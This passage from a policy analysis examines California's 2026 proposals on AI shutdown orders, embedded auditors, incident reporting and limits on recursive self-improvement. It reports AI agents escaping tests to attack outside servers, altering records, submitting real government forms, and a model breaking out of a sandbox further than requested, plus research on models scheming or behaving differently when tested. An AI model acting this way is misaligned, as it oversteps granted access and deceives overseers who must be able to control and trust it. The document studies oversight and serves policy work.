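The risk of a shutdown might also discourage investment in Californian AI companies. The effect is probably small if the power is limited to real emergencies, because a company whose model attacks hospitals will lose a lot of business anyway. It would be a much bigger worry if investors thought a governor could use the power for other reasons.

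### Ordering a shutdown before a judge hears the case

A state shutdown order would let officials close down a product worth billions of dollars before the company could defend itself in court. The US Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law, which normally means the owner gets notice and a hearing first. An official who acts alone may also be wrong, badly advised or acting out of spite.

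The federal order in June gives this objection some force. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and it had reviewed a demonstration of one being used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Stan reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Anthropic was not neutral, and the government may have known more than it wrote down. That is a good reason to make officials show their evidence to a judge, in private if necessary.

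American law allows the government to act in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1981, in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials order a surface coal mine to stop work immediately if it endangered the public. The Court accepted this partly because the law set reasonably specific standards for the officials and gave mining companies a prompt review. An order to stop mining also expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing.

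Food law is even closer to California's proposal. Since 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a company to stop distributing food that is likely to kill people or make them seriously ill. It must first give the company a chance to stop voluntarily, and offer a hearing within two days of the order. California's general procedure for emergency decisions already lets an agency with suitable regulations act at once against an immediate danger, as long as it begins a proper hearing process within ten days.

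The power would therefore be unusual only if California granted it without the safeguards that come with it elsewhere. The strongest version would combine an order that the company must obey at once with the court review that Anthropic asked for in October. Officials would give written reasons, and the order would lapse unless a judge extended it within perhaps three days, which is long enough to decide whether a model should stay off.

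Emergency orders tend to last. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding was justified because Boeing had to fix a dangerous design, but it shows that an emergency measure can turn into a long ban on a product. A long ban should require approval from more than one official.

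The comparison with other industries is weakest on evidence. A mine inspector can see a failing dam, and a laboratory can find salmonella in peanut butter. An official looking at an AI incident may have only a few strange records, a phone call from someone worried and a company that insists everything is under control. That uncertainty is a reason to keep shutdown orders short-lived, review them quickly and have technical experts on call, since a judge with the same records would find the decision just as hard.

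The penalty for defying a shutdown order has to be large enough to deter developers. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far less than a big developer could lose in a day without its main model, so the developer might rationally pay the fine and keep the model running. A daily fine that grows with revenue would work better, along with a court's ordinary power to punish people who defy its orders. Federal law determines whether California may order a shutdown that affects customers in every other state.

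### False reassurance

After the report came out, others repeated Anthropic's October warning about relying on kill switches alone. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argued that the "kill switch is dead" but containment is still viable. Smith wrote that companies should focus on limiting what an agent can reach, so that a misbehaving one does little damage before anyone stops it.

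Containment is better than shutdown when it works, because it prevents harm rather than responding to it. But containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got out, so a company also needs a way to stop its models. GovOps seems to have understood this, since it proposed protocols for containment and shutdown together.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argued that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. Without that ability, Verma argued, people can neither contain nor control the systems.

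A state official with the power to order a shutdown would depend on the developer, an auditor or a victim to report the problem, and might hear about it only after the AI agent had finished. GovOps also proposed faster incident reports, which would help with incidents that last for weeks, but if one lasted only an afternoon, the company's own staff would still have to notice it and be willing to switch off their model.

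## November 2026: the state's proposals for auditors inside AI companies

OpenAI's staff had the best chance of stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they misjudged the warnings. In the November report, GovOps proposed letting outsiders see such warnings too. It wanted the state to require independent safety testing and verification of AI companies, which is voluntary under SB 813.

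### What GovOps recommended

The checks would continue "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California. During training, an auditor could find out whether a model was learning to hack or design weapons, and whether anybody was monitoring it. During development, the auditor could look at the company's internal tests. After deployment, the auditor could check that the model's safeguards still worked when millions of people were using it.

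The early stages matter a lot because an auditor who came in only before product launches might not have known about the unreleased research model behind most of July's trouble.

It is hard to follow a model this closely from outside the company. Newsom's order had asked about placing auditors, known in the field as *embedded evaluators*, inside the largest developers. They can talk to staff and use internal systems during the work instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

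GovOps also recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or technical skill, Lost Coast Outpost reported. GovOps can already withdraw an IVO's approval under SB 813, but that is a mild punishment while companies may hire an unapproved auditor or none at all. If the law required companies to use a licensed auditor, an auditor that lost its licence could no longer do this work.

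The Legislature must still decide who selects the auditors and how AI companies' money reaches them. GovOps asked the state only to "consider" assigning evaluations to auditors itself. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. GovOps therefore assumed that the companies will pay, but they could pay auditors directly or through a state-run fund like the one Anthropic suggested in October.

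Lawmakers also need to decide which companies the duty covers. Newsom's order asked about onsite auditors only for large frontier developers, but his November summary refers to "companies". A permanent auditor would make little sense at a ten-person start-up that builds a scheduling app on another company's model.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that the bill carries out the November recommendations and in places goes further. State assignment seems to be one of those places, because GovOps had only asked lawmakers to consider it.

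### What happens when a company picks its own auditor

Suppose a developer hires an auditor for a year, with an option to renew, and the auditor finds that the developer's monitoring misses many of the cases it is meant to catch. The developer may have to delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars if the auditor calls this a serious failure, but the product goes out on time if the auditor calls it an area for improvement.

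The developer can put pressure on an auditor without threatening it, because it can hire another when the contract ends. The auditor's managers know this before they write the first draft, and so do the rival firms that want the contract. Over several years, auditors that companies find agreeable take business from difficult ones, even if nobody lies.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, which might otherwise stop working with them. His statement is unusually good evidence because it goes against his own interest in having people trust METR's work.

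METR's case also shows that changing who pays the auditor would not be enough. METR took no fee for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so it had no income from that job to lose, but it could still have lost the access to OpenAI's records and staff that it needed for the work. A legal right of entry would address that risk better than a payment fund.

Auditors can also depend on a company for their tools. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that METR spent the $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An auditor should be able to check a sample of the work with a different company's model, in case the first one tends to miss misconduct by models in its own family.

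Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is a well-documented warning about auditors paid by the companies they audit. Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, the firm took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

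Andersen's auditors were embedded too, many of them with permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters. They were close enough to see what was happening, and some of their colleagues objected, but Enron could choose another auditor and Andersen wanted the fees. California could therefore put auditors inside every large AI company and still get weak audits if the companies chose and paid them.

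Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It set up a federal board to inspect auditors' work, barred auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor instead of the executives, though the company still pays. AB 1405, the registry law, has similar rules against auditors checking their own work, but Sarbanes-Oxley went further in limiting how long one person can lead a company's audits.

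### Would state assignment work?

The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and a colleague, 2013). Each plant had to have its pollution audited every year, and normally chose and paid the auditor. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was well above it.

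For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

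This is strong support for taking the choice of auditor away from companies, with two reservations. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone, and California should therefore copy the repeat checks as well. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive for AI. A second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, but two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

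Assigning auditors would also create work for the state. Officials would need to know which auditors understand biology and which understand hacking, and they would have to hear companies' objections to auditors with conflicts of interest. They should probably let a company reject one name from a list for a stated reason, since a company that could reject names without limit would be choosing its own auditor again.

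A state official would also face pressure. On the day Newsom signed his order, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A governor could leave those evaluators off the list out of the same suspicion, or favour them out of sympathy with their views. Published criteria and a right to appeal the loss of a licence would limit both kinds of bias.

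Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, and Hadfield both counted on auditors competing for companies' business. If officials assign the work instead, auditors only have to impress the officials. That may be an improvement, since officials have no product to launch, but they would have to give good auditors more assignments, or mediocre auditors would get as much work as excellent ones.

A shortage of auditors would also weaken the power to revoke licences. Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, federal prosecutors made a deal with it instead of taking it to trial, and many people thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. If California had only four auditors able to test a frontier model, officials would hesitate to close one and would need smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new assignments.

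### The surcharge for CalCompute

GovOps wanted the surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that lawmakers planned in SB 53 but did not fund. The cluster could let university researchers run large models and learn to test them, and some might become auditors. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported on 1 December that the CalCompute consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and of the skills the workforce needs. During his campaign, Governor-elect Becerra supported funding the cluster.

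The surcharge probably wouldn't raise much. If five large developers each paid $5 million a year for audits and the state added 10% (the fees and rate are invented), it would collect $2.5 million a year. That would only cover what GovOps estimated for planning the cluster, with nothing left for chips. The surcharge would have to be many times larger to pay for a serious cluster.

Taking a percentage of audit fees would also make auditing more expensive, even though the state wants more of it. Companies that could choose their audit would have another reason to pick a cheap one over a thorough one. The charge would also raise nothing when an auditor, such as METR, works without a fee. The federal board that inspects accountants avoids these problems by charging public companies according to their market value. California could likewise charge large developers according to their revenue or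 the computing power they use, and split the money between auditors and CalCompute.

### The voluntary schemes of October and November

Two companies had started letting in independent evaluators before any law required it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now had access much like its own employees'. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models when they work out an answer.

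| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to employees' | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
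| Who pays | A matter for the two parties; METR took no fee for its Hugging Face inquiry | A matter for OpenAI and each assessor |
| Who can end it | Either side, within the terms of their agreement | Either side, within the terms of their agreement |

As written, Anthropic's scheme looks stronger, at least for METR, since its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. An agreed scope can leave out the most interesting part, as it did in August, when METR's inquiry at OpenAI excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. An advantage of OpenAI's scheme is that its four organisations use different methods, so they are more likely to notice different problems.

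The right to ask for a delay matters more if the delay can be long. A week gives OpenAI time to fix a security hole before criminals read about it, but three months might let it release a model and earn money from it before customers learn what the assessors thought. A law could prevent this, while still leaving time for security fixes, by setting a maximum delay.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to see the bank's records. A bank also can't end its examination, whereas Anthropic can end METR's. METR's staff do have one advantage, because METR can publish its findings and bank examiners must generally keep theirs secret.

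An auditor's independence from a company's rivals also matters. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. That doesn't mean Goodfire will treat OpenAI unfairly, and a small investment may not influence it. But if the state licensed auditors, it would have to decide whether such an investment disqualified one, and SB 813's rules focus on ties to the company being assessed.

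Both companies had told Newsom in October that they favoured auditors inside AI companies, so it would be too cynical to dismiss these schemes as an attempt to head off a law. The state can also learn from them before it writes rules. But a law would also cover large developers that have made no such agreement, and it would stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

### Are there enough auditors?

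CalMatters reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. All of them will be looking for the same auditors. In 2025, California State Assembly staff thought the "nascent industry" of AI auditing would need until 2030 to grow enough to handle even SB 53's simpler compliance audits.

METR takes part in both voluntary schemes, which suggests that the field is small. Because it works inside two fierce competitors, it has to keep each one's secrets from the other, and it would be hard to replace at either.

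The number of evaluators needed is less alarming if the duty covers only the biggest companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five large frontier developers in September 2025. If each needed six embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic, California would need 30. The European Union appointed 60 independent AI experts in June, according to The Next Web, though advising a regulator is a much lighter job than working inside a company.

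AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53 does. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. Mowshowitz wrote that AB 1 also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. Both changes are reasonable because a well-funded laboratory with no sales can build a dangerous model. But the state would have to find more evaluators, so it should start with the companies whose models are most capable and extend the duty to others as more evaluators become available.

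Paying auditors enough is a harder problem than finding enough of them. People who can find flaws in a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that made it. A fund financed by developers could offer competitive salaries, which grant-funded auditing organizations often can't. The state would also need a longer ban than AB 1405's on evaluators joining companies they have assessed, perhaps a year or two, and salaries high enough to compensate for it.

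### What an auditor can measure

An embedded evaluator can already do a good job of checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, and of reconstructing an incident from records. These tasks mostly take access and patience. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that reliable facts about what AI systems had done were "critical" for policymakers (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's own Hugging Face inquiry provided such facts when it corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked.

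Measuring what a model can do is less certain. A model that designs a working virus in a test has that ability, but if it fails, the auditor may have prompted it badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools. This makes it much easier for auditors to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A law that made them certify safety would force them to claim more than they know. It would be better to ask them to report what they tested, how hard they tried and what they found.

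The hardest job is finding out whether a model would misbehave when nobody is testing it. Hobbhahn (2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting this are getting worse. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies *scheming*, where a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) shows one reason. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information, and the share of test cases in which it did such things fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to remark in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers changed that reasoning to make the model more or less aware of being tested,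 its behaviour changed as well. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was in a test.

The best technical argument for embedding evaluators is that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently, but is less likely to do so during ordinary work inside the company, and an embedded evaluator can read the records of that work. Apollo has argued publicly that outside testing needs embedded evaluators to be meaningful. The argument is sound, though Apollo would gain business from such a rule.

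The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests being open about the limits of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI assurance levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods designed to catch a company or a model that is trying to deceive them. The paper treats the lower levels as the realistic goals for now.

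California could use such a scale to avoid promising too much. Without one, "independently verified" could mean anything from two weeks of interviews to a year inside the company, and customers couldn't tell which. If the law specified a level and raised it as methods improved, the state could start soon without claiming that auditors can already detect a model that hides its intentions.

### Trade secrets and security

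An evaluator with the same access as an employee can learn how a company trains its models, information that competitors would pay a lot for. The evaluator may also see unreleased models, unpatched security flaws and instructions for making weapons. A job at an auditing firm would be very attractive to a spy, particularly if the firm worked for several developers at once.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) list information security among the main drawbacks of letting outsiders check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, along with cost and damage to reputation. They think practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

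Many of the precautions are ordinary. The evaluator can work on the company's machines and take no copies, so the weights never have to leave the building. The company can log what the evaluator opens, as it should for its own engineers. An auditing firm with two competing clients can assign each a separate team and require a waiting period before anyone switches. Embedding evaluators protects confidential files better than sending them to an auditor's office, where the company can't see who reads them.

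Secrecy is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see. Evaluators could give a full report to the company and the state, and a shorter one to the public. Lawmakers would have to exempt the full report from public records requests, as SB 53 does for companies' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

The two voluntary schemes leave redactions largely to the company, which may remove embarrassing passages by claiming they are confidential. A state official with the full report could compare it with the published version and order the company to restore anything it had no good reason to remove.

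## November 2026: the state's proposals on incident reports, safety standards and AI that builds AI

An evaluator working inside an AI company may see an incident as it happens, but the state has to wait for the company to report it. SB 53 requires a report only if the incident fits a narrow definition. In the November report, GovOps proposed widening that definition and shortening the reporting deadline. It also proposed letting the state write minimum safety standards and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

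### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

State officials thought the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The California Legislature's text of the law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the attack apparently fit none of them.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What the attack involved | What was missing |
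|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights without permission, or changing or stealing them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | Agents with administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Any known theft of weights, and any known injury |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A cyberattack without meaningful human supervision | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
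| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control | Any known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents that altered some of their records | Clear evidence that they meant to deceive OpenAI's staff and not just an automated marker, and perhaps that the risk had increased |

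"Loss of control" is the plainest description of what happened in July, when hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers. The incident was not reportable under the Act because it injured no one. The Act sets no minimum severity for an injury, so a loss of control that broke one person's wrist would be reportable.

Lawmakers defined a critical safety incident slightly more broadly in the Act's whistleblower chapter, where the theft of a model's weights also counts if it leads to property damage. If thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to take $10 million from bank accounts, this would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter, but the developer would probably not have to report it.

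KQED also attributed the gap to an express exclusion in SB 53 for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It covers only deception in a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack practice targets. Deleting the exclusion would therefore have made little difference in July, because the attack would still not have involved an injury.

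The same gap excluded other incidents. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May, which became public only in September. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no escape had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

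Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the Act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true. The Department of Technology reviews each year which models and developers the Act covers, but the Act does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

### What a wider definition could include

Newsom had asked GovOps about covering loss-of-control incidents, and GovOps recommended expanding the reports that companies must make. In comments the governor collected, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that the proposal was very close to what he would have recommended, but that a lot would depend on the wording of the law.

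*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

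This was not a catastrophe, but a model that responds to a broken web page by using a live government system might do the same with something more important. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on the day Newsom signed his order, recommended requiring companies to report such near misses. It also recommended that the law cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

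A workable rule might require a report whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, or affects an outside person or system without permission. That would include the visa forms and the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that opens the wrong file on its own test machine.

The rule would also have to deal with tests in which researchers ask a model to escape. In one such test in April, KQED reported, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed system and send a message. The model did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet. The requested escape need not be reportable, but anything the model did beyond the request should be, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting almost anything by calling it a test.

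Incidents at outside laboratories need a reporting rule too. Fischer and Presta reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The simplest solution is to make both the developer and the tester responsible for telling the state, and let them file a joint report.

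### From 15 days to 48 hours

GovOps recommended cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The change would presumably not affect SB 53's separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The table applies both deadlines to two of OpenAI's alarms, on the assumption that the law had covered an agent escaping from a test.

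| OpenAI's alarm | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but let it continue | 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face | 29 June, 12 days before the attack |
| 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests | 3 August | 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public |

The shorter deadline would have helped a lot in June. A Cal OES official could have asked why the test was still running, and OpenAI's managers might have looked harder at the problem if they had had to sign a report about it. In July, the state would have learned only what was in the news that day.

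But the June report depends on when the reporting period starts. Under SB 53, it starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI could argue that its on-call staff saw an alarm but didn't discover anything reportable. SB 1047 started its 72 hours when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened. A new law should use similar wording so that a company doesn't get more time to report because it misjudged an alarm.

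California would still be stricter than other states. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but Fischer and Presta found that both states use essentially the same definition as SB 53. The European Union requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether European law required OpenAI to report the attack.

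A common objection is that 48 hours is too short to find out what happened, so companies will send vague or wrong reports. They may also report trivial events to be safe. There is some evidence of such over-reporting under data protection law. When a 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches took effect across Europe in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and about a third of the callers did not have a reportable breach.

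The first half of the objection is weak because SB 53 requires only a few basic facts at first and lets companies amend the report later. Waiting for a complete account can also delay warnings to those affected. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Fischer and Presta.

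Over-reporting is a better objection, especially if the definition includes near misses. Cal OES could ask for a report within 48 hours only when a model has escaped or affected someone outside the company, and accept a monthly list of smaller events. It might also find a pattern across a few hundred entries that it couldn't see in any single report.

GovAI suggested testing a "safe harbor", which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly. American pilots can similarly report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Protection for AI companies should cover the mistake that caused the incident but not a failure to fix it.

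Reporting an incident to California also does not warn the victim. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the companies a model has attacked. If OpenAI had told Cal OES about the Australian breach within two days, Australia might still not have been told. A new law should require developers to tell the victim directly at the same time as they tell the state.

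A deadline for reporting an incident only helps if the company notices it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, said competitors might find such safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

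Monitoring is not a bad idea just because OpenAI may well like making its competitors pay for the same safeguards. A law could require it only of large developers, which can afford it, and only for tests that give agents dangerous abilities. GovAI would also require developers to preserve data about incidents and make their agents easier to trace back to them. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents in July, it could have called OpenAI on the first day.

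### Minimum standards set by the state

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. GovOps proposed that, in the governor's words, "the state, not companies themselves," set baseline standards. According to Lost Coast Outpost, these would cover safety, security and transparency, and refer to national and international standards.

A complaint about OpenAI shows the weakness of the present system. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its Astra models (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, September 2026).

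If the accusation is right, California can penalise OpenAI because OpenAI made the commitment. A competitor with a vaguer framework could assess and publish less without breaking the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly said in 2025 that the Act holds companies to their own commitments. A baseline would hold both companies to the same minimum duties and stop the law from rewarding a company for promising little.

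The argument for letting companies write their own rules is that they know more than officials do. In the Carnegie study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which the state may lock in rules that don't work if it acts too early, but may leave people unprotected if it waits. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence before the state set its own rules.

That was a reasonable plan in 2025, and it still makes sense for questions nobody can answer yet, such as how to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions, but it is less persuasive for ordinary precautions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American and international rules and found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting a model's weights. California could start with those measures, then also require companies to watch agents during hacking tests and always have somebody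 on duty who can stop a run.

In October, three federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train advanced AI, Hoefer reported. California could make the most important ones compulsory rather than invent all of its own rules.

An agency should write the details, because the Legislature would struggle to update technical rules every few months. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project described the recommendation as state "authority to create" minimum standards, which suggests GovOps had something like this in mind. Companies would still write frameworks for the risks the standards did not cover. A company might treat the minimum as all it has to do, so the agency would need to raise it as methods improve.

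State standards would also provide the public target that Hadfield's plan for private regulators depends on. Newsom's September order did not include one. The auditing nonprofit AVERI specifically praised the combination of government standards and independent verification. An auditing group can be expected to support verification, but auditors do need a common minimum to audit against.

### Which companies the rules would cover

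The "baseline standards for all AI developers" that Newsom's office announced could vary with what a model can do, and the heaviest duties could stay with large frontier developers. Identical standards would not make sense, because a student who trains a small model to sort photographs does not need the same security as a company whose model can hack into banks.

According to AVERI's comments, GovOps also recommended that a company count as large if it invests significantly in AI research and development, whatever its revenue. SB 53 currently requires revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

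This is a clear improvement because investors can fund a frontier model long before customers pay for it. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a very capable model, and most of SB 53 would not apply to it until the year after its sales grew large.

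The right figure is less clear. The ballot measure proposed for 2026, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, used research spending above $500 million a year as one of its tests of company size. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 uses $100 million. The lower figure looks better for duties that cost little, like incident reporting, but may be too low for permanent evaluators while evaluators are so scarce.

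Spending is also easier to disguise than sales. A company might record the cost of training as a cost of serving customers, or have a partner pay for the chips. SB 53 already combines the revenue of companies under common control. A spending test should combine their research budgets in the same way and count donated computing power at its market price.

### AI that builds AI

Newsom's order did not mention recursive self-improvement (RSI), but GovOps recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It also recommended giving the state the power to cap the development and use of RSI. Officials could set a high limit or none at all, although Bullock joked that the report was "banning" RSI.

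The worry is that AI could speed up its own development. A company uses its best model to write software, run experiments and suggest designs for the next one, which is better at this work and so helps produce its own successor sooner. If this loop speeds up enough, people may have only days to test each model before the next is ready, and they may no longer understand how the models were designed. Senator Josh Becker said the growth could "blow through our ability to control it", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

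Mowshowitz wrote in December that RSI "could well be less than a year away", and this was one of his reasons for supporting limits he would not have endorsed a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily judge how close RSI is, and similar forecasts have been wrong before.

The companies are best placed to know how much of their research AI already does, but SB 53 does not require them to disclose it. This is a strong argument for requiring them to report it to the state, which could see the figures for every large developer without publishing the methods behind them.

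### How a cap could work

Newsom describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A cap based on this definition would be easy to avoid, because a company could have one employee regularly approve the model's plan. A cap on all the computing power used to automate AI research would be harder to avoid, but would also cover much more work.

| Activity at an AI company | Cap on AI design without human input | Cap on all automated AI research |
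|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks a model to fix a bug in training software | Not covered | Covered, unless the law exempts it |
| Agents run 500 experiments overnight that a researcher designed | Not covered | Covered |
| Agents choose the experiments and change the next model, and a manager approves the result | Debatable | Covered |
| A model designs and trains its successor alone | Covered | Covered |
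| A bank's programmers use the company's model to write banking software | Not covered | Not covered |

The law most needs to cover the third activity. A better definition would depend on whether people still choose the research direction and understand the changes before the company trains the next model on them. Embedded evaluators could judge this by reading the records and talking to researchers, though companies would dispute borderline cases. AVERI said the evaluators' first priority should be monitoring steps towards RSI.

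Ordinary coding help is difficult to count because it uses little computing power but may save a great deal of time. At a hypothetical company with a million chips, 3,000 engineers who each keep two chips busy with coding assistants would use 6,000 chips, or 0.6% of the total. If those assistants start experiments that occupy 300,000 chips, the experiments use 30%. The law would have to specify whether to count the chips that run the assistants or the chips that run their experiments.

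Counting the experiments makes more sense when agents chose them, because the agents' own "thinking" may use only a tiny part of the computing power. An exemption for small uses would then cover an engineer fixing a bug. Company systems usually record which job runs on which chips, so auditors could check the totals against those records and against electricity use. Checking the purpose of each job would be harder.

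Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. The bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

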